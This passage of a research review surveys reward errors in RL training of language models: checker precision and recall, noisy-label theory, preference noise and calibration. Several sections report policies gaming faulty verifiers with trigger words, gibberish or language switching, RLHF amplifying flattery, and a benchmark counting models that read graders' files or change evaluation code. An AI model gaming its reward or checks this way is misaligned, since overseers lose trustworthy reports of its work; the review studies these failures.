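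Tu and colleagues propose giving both models the same number of attempts and the same settings, plotting accuracy against the number of attempts, and reporting results from at least three seeds with a measure of their spread. They also ask for a memorisation check that uses partial problems, as Wu and colleagues did, and for at least one test set that passes it.

Tu and colleagues raise another problem with the exact-match rule itself. It gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never lowers the reward and sometimes raises it. On a set of factual questions, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters left 1,136 unanswered, while a reasoning model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left only 103. On the questions both attempted, the Qwen model's accuracy was 12.5% and the reasoning model's was 10.0%. DeepSeek-R1 also answered far more questions than the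 model it was built from, leaving 81 blank against 480, but its accuracy on the shared questions was higher, at 34.6% against 27.5%. A single accuracy figure would hide the difference between these two cases, so Tu and colleagues want researchers to also report the number of unanswered questions and the accuracy on shared ones.

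## How often do exact-match checkers err, and what do the errors do to training?

An answer checker can reward a wrong response (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). Researchers measure how often these errors happen by running the checker on responses that people or a strong language model have already judged. Precision is the share of accepted responses that are correct. Recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, so at a recall of 0.90, one correct response in ten gets no reward.

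On mathematics, exact-match checkers have very high precision but noticeably lower recall. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular checkers on answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a strong reasoning model. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the reference, and these agreed closely with two human annotators' judgments on a sample of 1,000. The table gives recall on four mathematics datasets and on a set of questions from subjects such as physics and finance.

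| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Average recall on the mathematics datasets ranged from 0.86 for the Verl checker, which mostly compares strings, to 0.93 for Math-Verify. Precision was at least 0.99 on mathematics and 0.98 on general science.

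Some of the answers are rejected for the same reason that a plain string comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference is 1/2. Matching others to the reference takes more than algebra. One problem asks for an acute angle, and the model answers 45° where the reference is π/4. Another asks at how many points the diagonals of a polygon cross. The reference is a binomial coefficient, and the model gives it multiplied out as n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24. A checker would also have to convert units to accept "180 minutes" for "3 hours".

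Recall was lower for the strong reasoning models than for weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to problems that only strong models solve, because the answers to those problems are harder to compare by rule. If they are right, a checker that works well at the start of a project will reject a larger share of correct answers as the models improve.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied only the responses that a checker rejects. They sampled four responses to each of more than 250,000 mathematics problems and collected the 226,000 responses that Prime Verifier, a common checker, marked wrong although they contained a boxed answer. Two language models re-examined these responses, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%) correct. A manual check of 200 found one mistake by the models. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in either the response's answer or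 the reference answer, followed by formatting, such as a missing space, and notation, such as an interval in one answer and an inequality in the other.

The 38.5% figure can be consistent with a recall of about 0.9 because it is a share of the rejected responses, while recall is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. The model wrote about a million responses. If the checker accepted nearly all of the remaining 770,000 or so, its recall was about 770/857, or 0.90.

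A checker's settings matter as much as the choice of software. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2026 audit by Xin that tested four configurations of common checkers on the same set of rewritten reference answers, all certified as mathematically equivalent to the originals. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers, and two configurations of a single library disagreed on 49.9%. These rates come from a stress test and do not show how often each checker would reject what a model actually writes. The audit also found a rare false positive in a rule-based checker, which accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

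### Random errors and the factor J

The effect of these mistakes on training is easiest to calculate when they are random, meaning that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. The true reward r\* is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and r is the reward the checker gives. The false-positive rate ρ⁺ is the probability that a wrong response earns 1, and the false-negative rate ρ⁻ is the probability that a correct response earns 0.

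A wrong response then earns ρ⁺ on average, and a correct one earns 1 − ρ⁻. One formula covers both cases:

E[r | r\*] = ρ⁺ + (1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻) r\*

The factor in brackets is the average reward for a correct response minus the average reward for a wrong one. Statisticians call it Youden's index, J.

A checker with a 2% false positive rate (ρ⁺) and a 12% false negative rate gives wrong responses an average reward of 0.02 and correct ones 0.88. The difference, J, is 0.86. GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, which removes the constant ρ⁺ and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. If three-eighths of the responses are correct, a correct response scores 0.54 above the mean on average with this checker, compared with 0.625 with a perfect one.

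GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the errors lower slightly, from 0.484 to 0.475 in a large group. Overall, the errors shrink the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong responses from 2.07 to 1.81, or 88% of its original size. Learning slows a little but continues in the right direction.

At J = 0, correct and wrong responses receive the same average reward. This happens if the checker decides by coin toss, or if it accepts 30% of correct responses and 30% of wrong ones. When J is below zero, wrong responses receive more reward on average than correct ones, so training favors them.

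Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this into a theory of how accuracy changes during training. In its simplest version, a response is either right or wrong, and p is the probability of a wrong one. With learning rate η and reward standard deviation σ, the rate of change is

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × [p(1 − p)]²

Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so whether mistakes become rarer or more common depends only on the sign of J. If J is above zero, p eventually falls to zero, however noisy the checker is. Noise would then change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

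They tested the theory by using GRPO, with no KL penalty, to train Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python programming problems. Unit tests judged each program, and the software then flipped the result at random with set probabilities. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| False positives | False negatives | J | Problems solved after training |
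|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change at J = 0 is as sharp as the theory predicts, but the evidence that noise does not change the final result is much weaker. Training stopped after two passes over the data, when the noisy runs with positive J were still 2 to 6 points behind the clean one, and Rad and colleagues say they cannot tell where the runs would have ended.

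Their own theory also predicts a different result when training includes a KL penalty. The policy then settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A smaller J weakens the effect of the reward, so the policy settles at a lower accuracy, and longer training does not close the gap. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. El Mansouri and colleagues, who also devised a correction for such noise, ran those experiments with a KL penalty, a fixed training budget and no clipping.

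The two rows at J = 0.3 suggest that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues say that their convergence rates support this, but the rates suggest the opposite. Near perfect accuracy, the remaining error shrinks as 1/t² if the checker has no false negatives, but only as 1/t if it has some.

The standard deviation of the rewards, σ, offers a better explanation. When a model solves 13% of problems, a checker with 70% false positives rewards about 74% of all responses, which makes σ about 0.44. A checker with 70% false negatives rewards about 4%, which makes σ about 0.19. J/σ is more than twice as large with the false negatives, so the formula predicts faster early learning in that case. The measured gains were 3.2 points with false negatives and 1.8 with false positives.

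### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

The best-known evidence that training can tolerate reward errors comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and correct ones earned 0. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without noise. With 40% of rewards reversed, J, the share of correct answers rewarded minus the share of wrong answers rewarded, is 0.2. At 50%, where J is zero, the model did not learn.

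Even here, J does not fully explain the results. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although J was 0.4. It also matters whether the errors affect whole groups or individual responses. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi also summarise, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

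Lv and colleagues studied how models cope with the errors of learned reward models, and used mathematics because they could control the error rate there. In one experiment they ignored the answer and rewarded only phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy still peaked above 70%. They then added the phrase reward to noisy reward models on open-ended tasks. This improved the results, apparently by raising the reward for good responses that the reward model had scored too low.

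The phrase result resembles the gains other Qwen models made from random rewards, and it too may reflect skills the model already had. The open-ended result shows that one particular correction helped, but not that a policy can tolerate a reward model that is wrong 40% of the time, because a reward model's mistakes, unlike coin tosses, depend on the style and content of the response.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They started with the dataset that had improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *Spurious Rewards*. Its reference answers were the model's own answers that had been marked wrong. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of them by hand and found that 8 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers but the original key listed only one, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise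 an equivalent form. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, they removed 16.4% of the dataset as correct and kept 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 when trained on these wrong answers than when trained on correct ones, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on newer competition problems. Training on the wrong answers did no better than rewarding the model for putting any answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, the trained model's solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than before training. Five modified versions of GRPO did not help. With half the labels wrong, all five, including a noise correction given the true error rates, scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

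Adding the primes below 20 shows why the two kinds of noise differ. Suppose that three of eight responses give the correct answer, 77, four count 1 as a prime and give 78, and one gives 76. If the software flips each reward with 40% probability, an answer of 77 earns 0.6 on average and any other answer earns 0.4, so the policy still moves towards 77. If instead the reference answer is 78, the four responses that give 78 earn 1 and the other four earn 0. The false-positive rate on this problem is then 4/5, the false-negative rate is 1, and J is −0.8.

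More samples do not help, because the same wrong answer earns the reward every time. The labels on other problems also come from the model's own mistakes, so a policy that counts 1 as a prime may be rewarded for it repeatedly. Zhu and Kang found that the average reward during training was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with the correct ones. This fits the explanation, since the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give.

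"Destructive" is a strong word for the mathematics results. The average loss across the benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100%, and few real datasets have only wrong labels. The experiment with human errors matters more in practice. The researchers found mistakes in 372 of 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected them. Five models with between 32 and 685 billion parameters scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original 600 examples than on the corrected set.

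### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

An error is systematic if it depends on a feature of the response, such as its format or a certain word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the error rates during training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this on a task where they controlled every checker error.

The task is to add and subtract decimal numbers, for example 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the true answer, so the policy's true accuracy can be measured even when it is trained with a faulty checker. The models were Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, and the difficulty was set so that both started near 20% accuracy and reached about 90% after training with an accurate checker. Each run had up to 500 steps, with four responses to each of 64 new problems per step. The table shows accuracy on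 fresh problems after training.

| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
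| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues sort the effects of checker errors on training into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors mostly caused delay, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the checker rejected half of its correct answers. When the checker rejected a common format, training was also only delayed, because the policy stopped using that format and then learned normally.

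In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first nearly all correct answers received no reward. Qwen then switched to Chinese, while OLMo inserted repetitive English words that made the language-detection software misidentify the language. Both models then improved at arithmetic.

The policies plateaued when the checker accepted approximate answers. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was close to 100%, so almost every response earned a reward of 1 and the policies had nothing to learn from. The word "Certainly" had much the same effect. Once the policy began putting it at the start of otherwise ordinary solutions, the reward no longer depended on the answer.

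"Python" caused a collapse because it changed how the policy solved the problem. The policy wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output, since it had no way to run the code. For the sum above, one response gave −33.05 instead of 79.637. These responses earned full reward, and they gradually replaced the arithmetic that the model had been able to do before training. (In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by contrast, writing code went together with correct answers.)

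Conditional advantage measures this difference between the two words. To calculate it, Egashira and colleagues score a batch of responses with the accurate checker, compute the usual advantages, and average them over only the responses that contain the trigger:

C(t) = average true advantage of the responses containing trigger t

In a group of eight responses with three correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1.29 and each wrong one has −0.77. If the trigger appears only in two correct responses, C is +1.29. If it appears in one correct response and three wrong ones, C is (1.29 − 3 × 0.77)/4, or about −0.26. A positive C means the trigger tends to accompany good solutions.

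They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different sequence of three tokens as the trigger. Four examples show the pattern:

| Trigger | Responses containing it before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

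The phrases "to the result" and "add the first" occur naturally in correct solutions, so they became more common along with good arithmetic. Eventually the faulty checker rewarded every response, and accuracy stopped improving. "Let me verify" was rare at first and appeared in worse-than-average responses. Rewards for correct answers eliminated it before the false rewards could make it common. "Reason step by" was more than twice as common. It comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt over and over without giving an answer.

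A low error rate before training therefore doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. With "reason step by" as the trigger, the checker had no false negatives, and at the start it accepted at most about 15% of wrong responses, even if every response containing the phrase was wrong. Accuracy fell to 2% even though J was at least 0.85, about the same as in the worked example of random errors, where the signal barely weakens.

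Another test, with approximate answers, supports the same conclusion. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value with one that accepted them on both sides. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first, but training with it went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because its errors pushed every estimate in the same direction.

The effect of a false reward also depends on the starting model and on how reliably the reward is given. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so it never received the false reward, and it learned almost as well as with an accurate checker. When the rule rewarded "python" only half the time, the policies did not exploit it. A wrong response with the word then earned 0.5 on average, while a correct response always earned 1.

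Using an accurate checker on some training steps can limit the damage. Using it on one step in ten turned the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it on every other step. The main results held across three random seeds, and a model with 32 billion parameters showed the same three outcomes. However, these results come from a single arithmetic task with triggers the researchers chose, and real checkers may have several interacting faults that are harder to find.

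### Natural errors during training

Exact-match checkers in mathematics usually err through false negatives, so the findings on injected errors suggest that these errors should mainly slow real training runs. The experiments in *TinyV* are broadly consistent with this. Early in training, 50% of the problems had no correct response in their group according to Prime Verifier, compared with 35% according to language-model judges. On the 15% of problems that account for the difference, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but the algorithm received no signal from it.

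To recover these cases, Xu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to re-examine every answer that the rule had rejected. Using this model added about 6% overhead to training and raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B on four benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from a benchmark they had built from problems with hard-to-check answers, where accuracy rose from 58.6% to 68.7%. The average on the other three rose by only 0.2 points, though it rose by 1.6 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Correcting false negatives thus helped most with the kinds of answer that the rule had been rejecting, and its effect on general mathematical ability is less certain.

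For code, the typical error is a false positive, because a handful of unit tests can miss a bug. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training in a preregistered experiment on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. One group of runs used those tests as the reward, and the other used a stricter set of about 105 per task. Everything else was the same, including the starting model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the 250 training tasks and the five random seeds.

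The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. On new tasks, the models trained with the strict tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the weak tests, and a difference of more than 0.75 points is unlikely given the data. The rate of false positives stayed flat over the 400 steps, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs. Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the model was already making and did not teach the model to exploit the tests.

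This result differs from the arithmetic experiments, where systematic false positives caused plateaus or worse. A likely reason is that the word "python" earned a reward on every arithmetic problem, while a program that wrongly passes three weak tests on one task doesn't help with the next, so the policy had no general trick to learn. Zhang makes no claim about larger models or longer training, which would give a policy more opportunity to find one.

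The study also gives developers a way to locate the problem before training, using little compute. Zhang sampled 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and counted those that passed the weak tests but failed the strict ones. These counts predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. The strict tests were themselves imperfect. In an audit of all 2,821 false positives that had earned a reward, only about 48% were definitely wrong code.

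Developers can use a language model as the verifier to avoid the false negatives of rules, but this can introduce false positives that the policy learns to trigger. Huang and colleagues compared verifiers by training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics. With Math-Verify alone, the trained model averaged 55.0% on six benchmarks. When a general-purpose model with 1.5 billion parameters rechecked the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, the average rose to 57.3%, and training took about 26% longer.

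Fine-tuning that small model for verification raised its recall from 0.49 to 0.62 and its precision from 0.68 to 0.73 on a fixed set of previously rejected answers. But it did worse as a source of rewards. The policy's best score was 55.6%, and after about 450 steps the training reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same policy fell. The policy had learned to earn rewards by answering with a single "{" or a long stretch of gibberish. In general science, training with the fine-tuned verifier slightly lowered the policy's score on a set of graduate-level questions, from 36.4% to 35.9%. Training with Math-Verify had raised it to 41.4%, even though Math-Verify's recall was only 0.47.

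Huang and colleagues also trained with xVerify-3B, a model-based verifier that did not fail in this way. It gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning. Its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training, and in separate tests it almost never accepted the symbols and gibberish that fooled the fine-tuned verifier. They suspect that misleading answers are more likely to affect the verdict when a verifier writes out its reasoning, but the two verifiers also differed in size and training data, so the comparison does not isolate that cause.

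Measuring the fine-tuned verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers would not have revealed its weakness, because no one had given "{" as an answer until the policy produced it. Gupta and Joshi therefore recommend measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training, and tracking a more trusted judgment alongside the reward.

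## What do human preferences contain that an exact-match check leaves out?

Even a checker that never made a mistake would give the same reward to every correct answer. A clear solution to the primes problem and a muddled one both earn 1. People care about many aspects of a response, including its truth, safety and tone, but the reward reduces them all to one number. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls this compression. Responses that people would rate very differently can then get the same score.

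Exact match gives only two scores, so many different responses get the same one. A learned reward can rank one correct answer above another, but it also reflects whatever else influenced the annotators.

### What a correct answer can still lack

Responses that pass a check can differ in quality. For example, a dull or padded response can meet a minimum word count. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tested a reward that gave a bonus to responses that passed the check if a judge model scored their quality above average. Models trained with this bonus generally scored higher on quality than models trained with the paper's own method, which uses no judge, but they did worse on most other measures. Training and testing used the same grading prompt, so part of the quality gain may be specific to how that judge scores.

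Many requests have no reference answer. A program could check the student's email to a professor for the word "sorry", but a rude email can contain it too. Even in mathematics, an answer check doesn't measure how readable a response is. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages in its reasoning, and this did not lower its reward as long as the final answer matched.

The check also ignores the reasoning, which Wang and colleagues warn encourages guessing and fabricated justifications. Human annotators can catch a bad argument, but only if they read it closely and understand it, and they can also approve an answer because it sounds authoritative.

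Exact match also never rewards a policy for admitting ignorance, and it doesn't measure how the policy obtained a result. A policy with access to files would get a reward of 1 whether it solved the problem or copied the solution from a file that the graders left behind.

### Estimating a reward and searching for a success

Exact-match rewards and rewards learned from human preferences pose different statistical problems. Liu and colleagues treat RLHF as a problem of estimating hidden scores from noisy comparisons. If 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, it takes about 200 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this preference from an even split at the usual 5% significance level.

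No one collects 200 comparisons for every pair, so a reward model has to generalise from other pairs. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the language model converts each response into a list of numbers (4,096 for a Llama model with 7 billion parameters). The reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the comparisons determine the weights. The reward model scores a new response by its resemblance to responses that annotators have judged.

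With exact match, one check settles whether an answer is right, apart from the checker's occasional errors. The hard part is producing a right answer. If a policy solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of eight responses has a 0.8% chance of containing a success, and a group of 64 has a 6% chance. In groups without a success, all the advantages are zero.

A learned reward rarely leaves the policy without a signal, because even when eight sampled answers all fail, it gives them slightly different scores. But the failure with the highest score may not be the one closest to a solution. Extra computation helps find more successes by drawing more samples, but improving the estimate of what people want takes more human judgments, and for some kinds of noise even those don't help.

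### Where preference noise comes from

The same person may choose differently between the same two responses on different days. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of them. The figure was 73.9% where their original preference was strong and 58.6% where it was slight.

If a person picks their usual favorite with probability p, they repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². If all pairs are equally difficult, a repeat rate of 68% corresponds to p = 0.8, or one slip in five choices. Some of the changed choices may have been real changes of mind. Slips, like the random checker errors in the previous section, shrink the estimated gap between two responses, but the preferred one still comes out ahead with enough comparisons.

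Human preferences differ from person to person. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts independently judged each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the comparisons. Fleiss' kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.428. Kappa was higher for law and regulation (0.503) than for the arts (0.348), which suggests that taste accounts for some of the disagreement.

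In other recent studies, agreement between annotators varies with the task, the number of options and the number of annotators. Agreement was close to 80% on 300 prompts in *TaP* (2025), where annotators could also declare a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels. All three agreed on 39.2% of the samples, and all three chose different labels on 8.3%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five judges agreed on only about a quarter of the items, though five people have more chances to differ than two or three.

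Low agreement between people doesn't by itself prevent a reward model from predicting the majority's preference well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats 71.4% as a practical ceiling on the accuracy of any model trained on its labels, which would be right if every pair were either unanimous or evenly split. But if just under 83% of experts favored the same response in every pair, two experts would agree about 71% of the time, while a model that always chose the majority's favorite would match an individual expert almost 83% of the time.

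**Preferences depend on context.** A user who usually likes short answers may want a long one about a contract. In *PairPref* (2026), two annotators judged whether a user's known preference applied in each of 400 situations, and they agreed in 99.25% of them. They chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62.0%, though a difference over a single reply counted as disagreement. People can agree about when a preference matters and differ over what would satisfy it. If the training data omit the situation, even perfectly consistent choices look contradictory, because the user picks the short answer in one comparison and the long one in the next.

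As Zeng and colleagues explain, a reward function requires transitive preferences, meaning that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Pooled choices can be intransitive even when each individual's choices are transitive. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three annotators then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

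No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the three answers equal scores and predicts an even split for each pair, although the true split is two to one. Whichever answer the policy gives, two-thirds of the annotators would have preferred the same alternative.

A bias that all annotators share is hard to detect because it looks like agreement. Wang and colleagues list excessive length and sycophancy (flattering users, or agreeing with them when they are wrong) among the features that policies exaggerate to get higher scores from a reward model.

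A reward model can learn the wrong thing even from careful choices. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check the latest sources. The annotator preferred the second answer, but it was more accurate, longer and more cautious, so this comparison alone doesn't show which of those qualities mattered.

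Training can turn a slight bias in annotators' choices into an extreme one in the model. Suppose annotators choose the flattering version of an otherwise identical answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the flattering version's reward is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of flattery by exp(0.20/0.05), or about 55. A model that flattered users half the time before training would do so 98% of the time afterwards.

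In *TaP*, language models that served as annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for human annotators, but shared biases would also produce high agreement.

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a handmade reward for citations, legal jargon and length, using neither human ratings nor an answer check. As this proxy reward climbed, the average response grew from 107 to 193 words and accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, an extreme case of overoptimisation. Most responses reached the 256-token limit before they got to the answer, so a higher limit might have made the drop in accuracy smaller.

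### Two groups of annotators

Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the concise answer to a question and 40% always choose the detailed one, and none of them choose by mistake. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the fitted reward for the concise answer is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A policy that maximises this reward without limit gives the concise answer every time, so the 40% never get the answer they prefer.

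More comparisons make the estimate more precise but don't change this result. The standard error of the 60% figure is about 5 points with 100 comparisons and about half a point with 10,000. The gap settles at 0.41, which correctly summarises the pooled choices but doesn't describe the preferences of anyone in either group.

The same data could come from a population in which everyone prefers the concise answer but picks the other by mistake 40% of the time. Always giving the concise answer would please everyone there. Two randomly chosen annotators agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²) in both populations, so comparing different people's choices can't tell the populations apart. Asking the same people twice can, because members of the two groups would always repeat their choices, while the error-prone annotators would do so only 52% of the time. A developer therefore needs to know who made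 each choice, no matter how many comparisons they collect.

A less decisive policy doesn't solve the problem either. If the reference model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, the best policy gives the concise answer 60% of the time. A random user then gets their preferred answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, compared with 60% if the policy is always concise. To satisfy both groups, the policy has to adapt to the user or ask what they want.

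Exact match gives two correct answers the same reward, so the theoretical best policy produces them in the same proportion as the reference model. That proportion has no particular connection to what users want.

### Confidence after training on outcomes

Training on outcomes alone can also change behavior that the reward ignores, such as calibration. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To compute the expected calibration error, researchers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

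In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this error before and after RLVR. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs to create uncertainty. The reward was an exact string match. In a separate run, they used 15,000 mathematics problems. During testing, they asked the models to state their confidence.

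| Training data | Test data | Accuracy before and after | Calibration error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 63.0% | 0.53, 0.37 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.3%, 53.9% | 0.40, 0.46 |
| Mathematics | Three mathematics datasets | 56.1%, 72.9% | 0.39, 0.26 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 47.8%, 52.5% | 0.45, 0.49 |

Calibration error fell on the kind of task used in training and rose elsewhere. A model that claimed to be certain of everything would have a calibration error equal to its share of wrong answers. After training on HotpotQA, the model's calibration error exactly matched that share, at 0.37 on HotpotQA and 0.46 on the other datasets. So the error fell on HotpotQA because the model got more answers right, and its stated confidence had become useless for telling which answers were right.

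The starting model was already badly overconfident, and it never had to state its confidence during ordinary RLVR training, so the reward did nothing to keep its stated confidence accurate. When Damani and colleagues added a penalty for misstated confidence, calibration error on HotpotQA dropped to 0.03, with accuracy almost unchanged at 62.1%. They also had the model reason about its uncertainty, which helped, but most of the improvement remained when they left that step out at test time. This suggests that the poor calibration came mainly from the missing reward term, since reinforcement learning can also teach calibration.

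*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) also reports that confidence rose when Qwen3-8B was trained with GRPO. The model's average confidence on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and a calibration error that counts only overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

They explain this by assuming that a model's more confident responses are more often correct. Reinforcing correct responses then also reinforces confidence, even when the model is already overconfident. They also argue that, without a term to preserve variety, maximising accuracy must concentrate all the probability on a single response. This claim is too strong, because any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward.

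### Willingness to say "I don't know"

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four models with PPO on about 40,000 competition problems and tested them on problems that have no answer. One test problem originally concerned subsets of the whole numbers from 1 to 2015, but the altered version refers only to "some positive integers", which is too little information to solve it. The prompt told the models to put "I don't know" in the answer box if they did not know the answer.

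Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems. After training, it declined 8%, and the other three models declined 1% or fewer. Shi and colleagues then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. With this change, three of the models declined 79% to 85% of the word problems. The fourth, a small mathematics model, declined only 4%, though it learned to decline when more of the training problems were unanswerable. Accuracy on solvable problems usually fell by five points or less, and by up to ten points on one test of 40 problems.

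The refusals also spread to unanswerable factual questions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of them, up from 9% under ordinary training. But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so the test could not detect whether the model had become reluctant to answer factual questions in general.

Comparisons of released models suggest a similar loss. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models recognised unanswerable questions less often than the instruction-tuned models they came from, even in subjects covered by their training. They sometimes expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but gave a definite answer anyway. A prompt that described when not to answer made them abstain more often, so part of the problem is a tendency to answer. This fits Tu and colleagues' finding that RLVR makes models attempt more questions.

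*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap in newer models and attributed it to reasoning training. That training can include imitating another model's reasoning as well as reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues tested the same models before and after reinforcement learning, so their experiment is better evidence about the effect of the reward.

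### Shortcuts when a model can use tools

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, studied whether models reach results by honest means. The benchmark gives a model a command line, files and a multi-step task that can be solved honestly, such as cleaning data and training a small prediction model. It records the model's commands and counts exploits, such as reading the grader's private files, changing the evaluation code or faking an intermediate result.

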